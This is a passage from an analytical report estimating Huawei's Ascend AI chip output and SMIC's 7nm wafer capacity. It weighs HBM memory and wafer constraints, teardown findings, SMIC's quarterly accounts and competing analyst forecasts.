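The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and called the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues had written in September 2025 that they believed this route had closed, though others might remain open. A year later, Reuters' sources still described grey-market HBM reaching Chinese chipmakers.

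Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is limited support, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a Huawei plan. Revenue gives slightly more independent support. At early-2026 prices of about 60,000 yuan for a 950PR and 90,000 for a 910C, Epoch AI's numbers for those two models imply about $12.5 billion in sales. The FT reported in May that Huawei expected about $12 billion for the year from orders already received, most of them for the 950PR. That leaves almost nothing for the 950DT, but Huawei did not plan to release it until the fourth quarter.

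| Source | Date | Finished chips | Compute dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Output in 2025** | | | |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | May 2025 | 700,000 | Not given |
| Kessler, in Combs | June 2025 | At most 200,000 (capacity) | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | About 1.46 million* |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs, plus other models | Up to 1 million |
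| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Not given |
| **Output in 2026** | | | |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 500,000–600,000* |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | About 700,000* | Up to 1.6 million |
| McGuire, median and aggressive | December 2025 | 1 million and 2 million | 2 million and 4 million* |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 3 million* |

*Calculated from the source's chip mix, before packaging losses.

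### Memory or wafers

Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. That would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, fewer than Huawei made in 2025. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if memory were not a limit.

The higher figure, five million 910Cs, would need about 46,000 wafers a month at a die yield of 30 per cent and a packaging yield of 75 per cent. That is three quarters of the 60,000 a month that the same report forecast for all of SMIC's advanced production in 2026. At CSIS's 20 per cent die yield, even the full 60,000 would give only 4.3 million chips. The lower figure, 300,000 910Cs, would need only about 4,200 wafers a month at a 20 per cent yield, so if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, memory would limit its output long before wafers did.

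TrendForce and Nikkei Asia's sources nevertheless described wafer capacity as the scarce input. TrendForce was writing about Cambricon, but the 950PR could make wafers scarce for Huawei too. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, is half that of the 910C. Epoch AI infers that it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already made in volume. Huawei aimed the chip at prefill, the stage when an AI model processes a user's prompt before answering. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved, so slow memory delays it less.

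If Epoch AI is right, Huawei can build 950PRs without using any HBM, and each one adds to the number of wafers it needs. The table below gives estimates of the wafers required for Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's 2026 output. The estimates use the 80 per cent packaging yield and, for the 950 models, a range of 29 to 54 good dies per wafer. The low end is based on N+3's reported yield and the high end on the 910B's lower defect density.

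| Model | Working dies needed | Wafers per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 750,000 950PRs | 1.88 million | 2,900–5,400 |
| 320,000 950DTs | 0.8 million | 1,200–2,300 |
| 430,000 910Cs | 1.08 million | 0 if all dies came from TSMC; 5,600 if all came from SMIC |
| Total | 3.75 million | 4,100–13,300 |

The total is between 7 and 22 per cent of a 60,000-wafer capacity. That is an average over the year, and the share would have been higher in the months when SMIC made most of the 950 dies. Even so, the 950PR doesn't by itself explain a general shortage of 7nm wafers. It could easily cause a shortage on N+3, the process used for the 950, because N+3 lines may be a small part of total capacity. Cambricon and the other N+2 customers would then lose wafers only if SMIC converted N+2 lines to N+3.

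The 950PR may not avoid HBM altogether. The people who spoke to Reuters in March said that the standard version used conventional DDR memory and cost about 50,000 yuan, while a premium version with HBM cost about 70,000. Huawei describes the chip's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a proprietary form of HBM, but doesn't say who makes it or how. Epoch AI argues that it isn't HBM because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies, though it allows that CXMT could have designed a hybrid. If many of the 750,000 chips are premium versions, they compete with the 950DT for scarce HBM stacks.

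Prices in September 2026 suggest that memory was still the tighter limit for chips that need HBM. Reuters' sources said Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, and that grey-market HBM typically cost several times what buyers outside China paid. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had also raised prices, so the memory shortage had reached designers whom TrendForce expected to run short of wafers as well. The price of the 950PR had risen by about a third since January, but costlier memory, scarce N+3 wafers or strong demand could each explain that. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

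More wafers from SMIC would therefore have helped Huawei mainly to make more 950PRs in 2026. Huawei could not have used extra dies for the 950DT until CXMT, which makes memory on separate lines from SMIC's, supplied more HBM. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 55,000 in 2027. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75 per cent of the resulting HBM in 2026 and a slightly smaller share in 2027 as other Chinese designers compete for it.

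### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Chip counts are a poor guide to computing power because Ascend models differ so much in performance. Epoch AI converts the counts into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The 910C does not support 8-bit arithmetic directly, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit operations per second by the H100's 989 trillion.

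In computing power, an Ascend 950 of either type counts as about half an H100, and a 910C as about 0.8. The 910C is older but more powerful because it contains far more silicon. The 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 therefore provide nearly 40 per cent of Huawei's computing power that year, although they make up less than 30 per cent of the chips. All of them depend on foreign memory. Because Huawei is shifting towards the 950, its computing power also grows more slowly than its number of chips. If the 2025 mix matched Patel and colleagues' estimate, and a 910B has half the power of a 910C, the number of chips rises by almost 90 per cent in 2026 but computing power by only about 50 per cent.

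Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for the 5.9 million chips it expects from Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and reaches only 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. McGuire's two million chips also came to about 4 per cent, because he assumed higher production at Nvidia too. The measure counts only rated arithmetic performance, not memory, networking or software. Epoch AI thinks the real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is much less mature and leaves more of each chip's capacity unused.

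## What teardowns, company accounts and wafer shares show

Almost every figure so far is an estimate, a forecast or a plan. Outsiders can get more direct evidence by taking apart a Huawei phone to find out how SMIC made its processor, and by reading SMIC's quarterly accounts. Neither gives a figure for 7nm capacity, but both help to narrow the estimates.

### What a teardown can identify

In a teardown, engineers remove a chip from a product, cut through it and measure its smallest features under an electron microscope. The spacing of transistor gates and metal lines differs between manufacturing processes, so engineers can identify the foundry and process by comparing the measurements with those of earlier chips.

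TechInsights first found N+2 in a commercial product, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, in August 2023. In May 2025, Huawei launched a folding laptop amid rumours that SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin X90, on N+3. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) identified the process as N+2. That December, TechInsights reported that the Kirin 9030, from the Mate 80 Pro Max phone, was the first processor it had found on N+3. Bloomberg Law's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) quotes TechInsights' verdict that SMIC had achieved "incremental but meaningful scaling".

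TechInsights concluded from the laptop that SMIC probably couldn't yet make N+3 chips at scale. That was reasonable but uncertain, because designers choose a process long before a chip goes on sale, so SMIC could already have been making N+3 chips for a later product. The phone is stronger evidence because it was on sale with an N+3 chip, which means SMIC must have been making N+3 wafers for commercial use before December 2025.

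A teardown of the phone does not show how many wafers SMIC made, because the processor would look the same whether yields were high or low. If the Kirin 9030 is about the size of the Kirin 9020, a wafer holds about 460 of them. At a yield of 60 per cent, the middle of CSIS's range for phone chips, about 275 would work, and ten million phones a year would need about 3,000 wafers a month. At TrendForce's 20 per cent yield for N+3, the same number of phones would need about 9,000 wafers a month.

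Engineers who took apart a 910C, a Huawei AI chip, found TSMC dies and Korean memory, which confirms that Huawei was drawing on its stockpiles. But teardowns of a few samples cannot show what share of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies.

The Kirin 9030 and Huawei's newest Ascend chips both use N+3, according to Nikkei Asia, so the disagreement over whether N+3 counts as 7nm now affects both chip families. Suppose SMIC could make 30,000 N+2 wafers a month in mid-2025, and 25,000 N+2 wafers plus 35,000 N+3 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Its 7nm capacity would have doubled if N+3 counts as 7nm, but fallen by a sixth if N+3 counts as 5nm.

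Wafer counts can also understate progress, because a line that SMIC converts to N+3 will process fewer wafers, each with more transistors.

### What SMIC's accounts can and cannot show

SMIC had record revenue of $3.01 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $3.19 billion, another record, in the third, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). The table compares both quarters with the third quarter of 2025. The capacity figure for that earlier quarter comes from *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*, and the capital spending figure comes from Quartr's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International (981) Q3 2025 earnings summary*.

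| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $2.38 billion | $3.01 billion | $3.19 billion |
| Share of capacity in use | 95.8% | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Capacity, 8-inch wafers per month | 1.02 million | 1.097 million | 1.117 million |
| The same in 300 mm wafers | 453,000 | 487,000 | 496,000 |
| Capital spending | $2.39 billion | $1.84 billion | $1.09 billion |

The company attributed the growth partly to AI, but mostly not to AI processors. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) reports that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited second-quarter growth to AI-related chips, returning overseas orders and a shift to local manufacturing. Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that he said the AI-related chips that beat expectations in the third quarter included specialty memory, controllers and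 BCD chips, which manage power. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, by Everbright Securities analysts 付 and 王 (2026), adds that SMIC moved capacity from phone and consumer chips to memory and BCD. These supporting chips go into AI servers and other equipment, and foundries can make many of them on much older processes.

SMIC's 2026 half-year report (中芯国际, *2026 年半年度报告*) splits revenue by region, use and wafer size, but not by process. The use categories are phones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industry and cars, none of which clearly covers Ascend wafers. SMIC describes its capital spending as mainly for expansion but doesn't name the processes. It lists no research projects for processes finer than 28nm, even though the Kirin 9030 had been on sale for months. SMIC also withheld some information as trade secrets, so the lack of any mention of 7nm is not evidence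 against an expansion.

The totals set loose limits on how much 7nm capacity SMIC could have added. Its overall capacity grew by about 43,000 300 mm wafers a month in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Going from 30,000 to 60,000 at 7nm would have taken about 70 per cent of that growth. Going from 45,000 to 90,000 during 2026 would be harder, because it would take another 45,000 and SMIC added only about 17,000 in the two quarters to September, or roughly 34,000 a year. AnySilicon reports that SMIC added about 8,000 300 mm wafers a month in the second quarter, which was almost all of that quarter's growth.

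These limits assume that SMIC expands 7nm capacity by adding lines, but it can also convert old ones. Reuters' *SMIC profit more than triples on AI driven chip demand* reports that the company planned to adjust existing capacity and speed up new lines. If SMIC replaced 14nm wafers with 7nm ones, total capacity could stay flat or fall while 7nm capacity rose.

SMIC's revenue, another rough check, rose by about $808 million between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. An extra 30,000 7nm wafers a month is 90,000 a quarter, which at a hypothetical price of $10,000 each would bring in $900 million, more than the whole increase. Since other chips clearly contributed to the growth, SMIC was probably not selling that many more 7nm wafers by September unless it charged much less. However, SMIC does not publish the price, and the target the FT reported was for capacity rather than sales, with three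 months left to meet it.

The accounts are more useful for examining why the starting figures differ. SemiAnalysis's 45,000 and Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 can both be right only if SMIC left more than 25,000 wafers' worth of capacity idle. 文's *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (2026) gives SMIC's utilisation in the third quarter of 2025 as 95.8 per cent, which leaves only about 19,000 idle across the whole company. Utilisation was lower in the second quarter of 2026, leaving about 31,000 idle, but 7nm would have had to account for four fifths of that despite the shortage. Idle capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless SemiAnalysis counted tools that SMIC had not yet included in its published capacity.

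Capital spending is harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026 it was less than half its level of a year earlier. This might suggest a slower expansion, but SMIC had already stockpiled many tools, and installing them would add capacity without much new spending. Spending is also uneven. It rose 18 per cent from the first quarter to the second, according to Yicai Global's *China's SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter*.

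In the third quarter, SMIC also invested $1.31 billion in associates, companies in which it holds a stake without control. That was more than its own capital spending, and it had invested $958 million in associates the quarter before. 凤凰网 notes that SMIC did not name the recipients. Some of its associates are investment funds, so the money may not have paid for new plants. If some of it did, those plants' spending and capacity would probably not appear in SMIC's totals.

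### How the wafers are divided

Only some of the extra 7nm wafers would become AI chips. At the yields CSIS reported, one N+2 wafer gives about 275 phone processors or six working 910Cs. Six 910Cs bring in about $80,000 at the early-2026 board price of about $13,400. The same wafer's worth of phones would bring in as much at $290 each, and Huawei's flagship models cost well over that. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that Ascend dies received a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity because phone processors made better business sense. These figures fit that view, although they are sales rather than profits, and customers are also paying for memory, screens and other parts.

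The Ascend 950's smaller dies change the comparison, because a wafer gives roughly 12 to 22 finished 950PRs, depending on the defect density. At about 60,000 yuan each, they bring in $104,000 to $193,000 per wafer. For a wafer of phone chips to match that, each phone would have to bring in about $380 to $700, if phone chip yields stayed the same.

Patel and colleagues expected more wafers to go to AI chips for strategic reasons too. Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still order processors from TSMC, so China does not need SMIC's scarce lines to supply its phone industry. They also believed that Huawei was getting networking chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends. In their baseline, Ascend got at most 20,000 wafers a month, a third of the 60,000 they forecast for 2026. They wrote that this would produce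 "millions" of dies per month, but 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million 910B dies, even if every die works. At a 20 to 30 per cent yield, that many wafers each month would produce about four to six million working dies a year.

The argument about Oppo and Xiaomi is weaker for Huawei, which cannot openly buy its Kirin processors from TSMC and would have to give up part of its phone business. In late 2025 it was instead using N+3, the process the Ascend 950 would need, for the Mate 80 Pro Max. SMIC's phone revenue fell by about 10 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly $440 million. That would fit a shift from Kirin to Ascend, but phone revenue also includes cheaper chips for other phone makers, and SMIC described the whole phone market as weak.

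Officials help decide which designers get capacity, so prices and profits may matter less than usual. According to Nikkei's sources, Huawei, Cambricon and T-Head had more official support than the server maker Sugon, which was ahead of Moore Threads and MetaX. Officials could move wafers from phone chips to AI chips even if phone chips earned more, or reserve some for smaller designers that Huawei would prefer to squeeze out. Huawei's move to N+3 could also help those designers by freeing N+2 wafers.

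A circulated estimate gives Huawei 43 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon 11 per cent, but these shares are not reliable enough to use. They appear to come from 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, an article that a contributor posted under a pen name on the Chinese technology site TMTPost in July 2026. The contributor cites no source for the split, and the article's figures conflict. It gives SMIC's N+2 target as 70,000 wafers a month, with 15,000 (21 per cent) for Huawei and 3,000 to 4,000 (4 to 6 per cent) for Cambricon. The stated shares would fit a total of about 35,000, half the target. Elsewhere the article gives Cambricon 14 per cent, as well as a separate 30,000 wafers a month of "7nm+" capacity, twice Huawei's whole N+2 allotment.

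Market shares don't measure SMIC's output. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but Huawei can fill some of those orders with old TSMC dies, and the figure excludes its phone chips, which also use SMIC wafers.

### New lines in Beijing and outside SMIC

SMIC's Shanghai plants had little room for a large expansion, so new sites would be a useful sign of one. Three people told Nikkei that Liang Mong-Song, SMIC's other co-chief executive, had advised on reproducing the Shanghai 7nm process at the company's Beijing plants. They gave no volumes, and an executive told Nikkei that SMIC does not describe any of its plants as "advanced". In May 2026, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* still described a doubling of wafer capacity at foundries such as SMIC as a possibility.

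It is unclear whether any of the three plants intended for Huawei opened on schedule. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, 27 per cent more than the year before, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But they wrote in September 2025 that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips. In 2026, heise online, drawing on Reuters, wrote that Huawei was reportedly operating its own plants, some of them with SMIC, but did not give their processes or output.

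Neither PengXinWei nor Dongguan Guangmao, two companies linked to Huawei, appears to have been making advanced chips in volume in early 2026. Nikkei described PengXinWei as a research base with pilot lines, which engineers use to test a process before mass production. Making advanced chips was still only a goal for Dongguan Guangmao.

Hua Hong had got further and could reportedly already make 7nm-class chips in early 2026, according to heise, which also said Biren planned to use the line. One of Nikkei's sources said Huawei had given technical support. It is not publicly known whether Hua Hong reached its expected several thousand wafers a month by December. An output of 3,000 a month would be a twentieth of the 60,000 forecast for SMIC. At CSIS's yield, it would give about 48,000 working dies the size of a 910B's each month.
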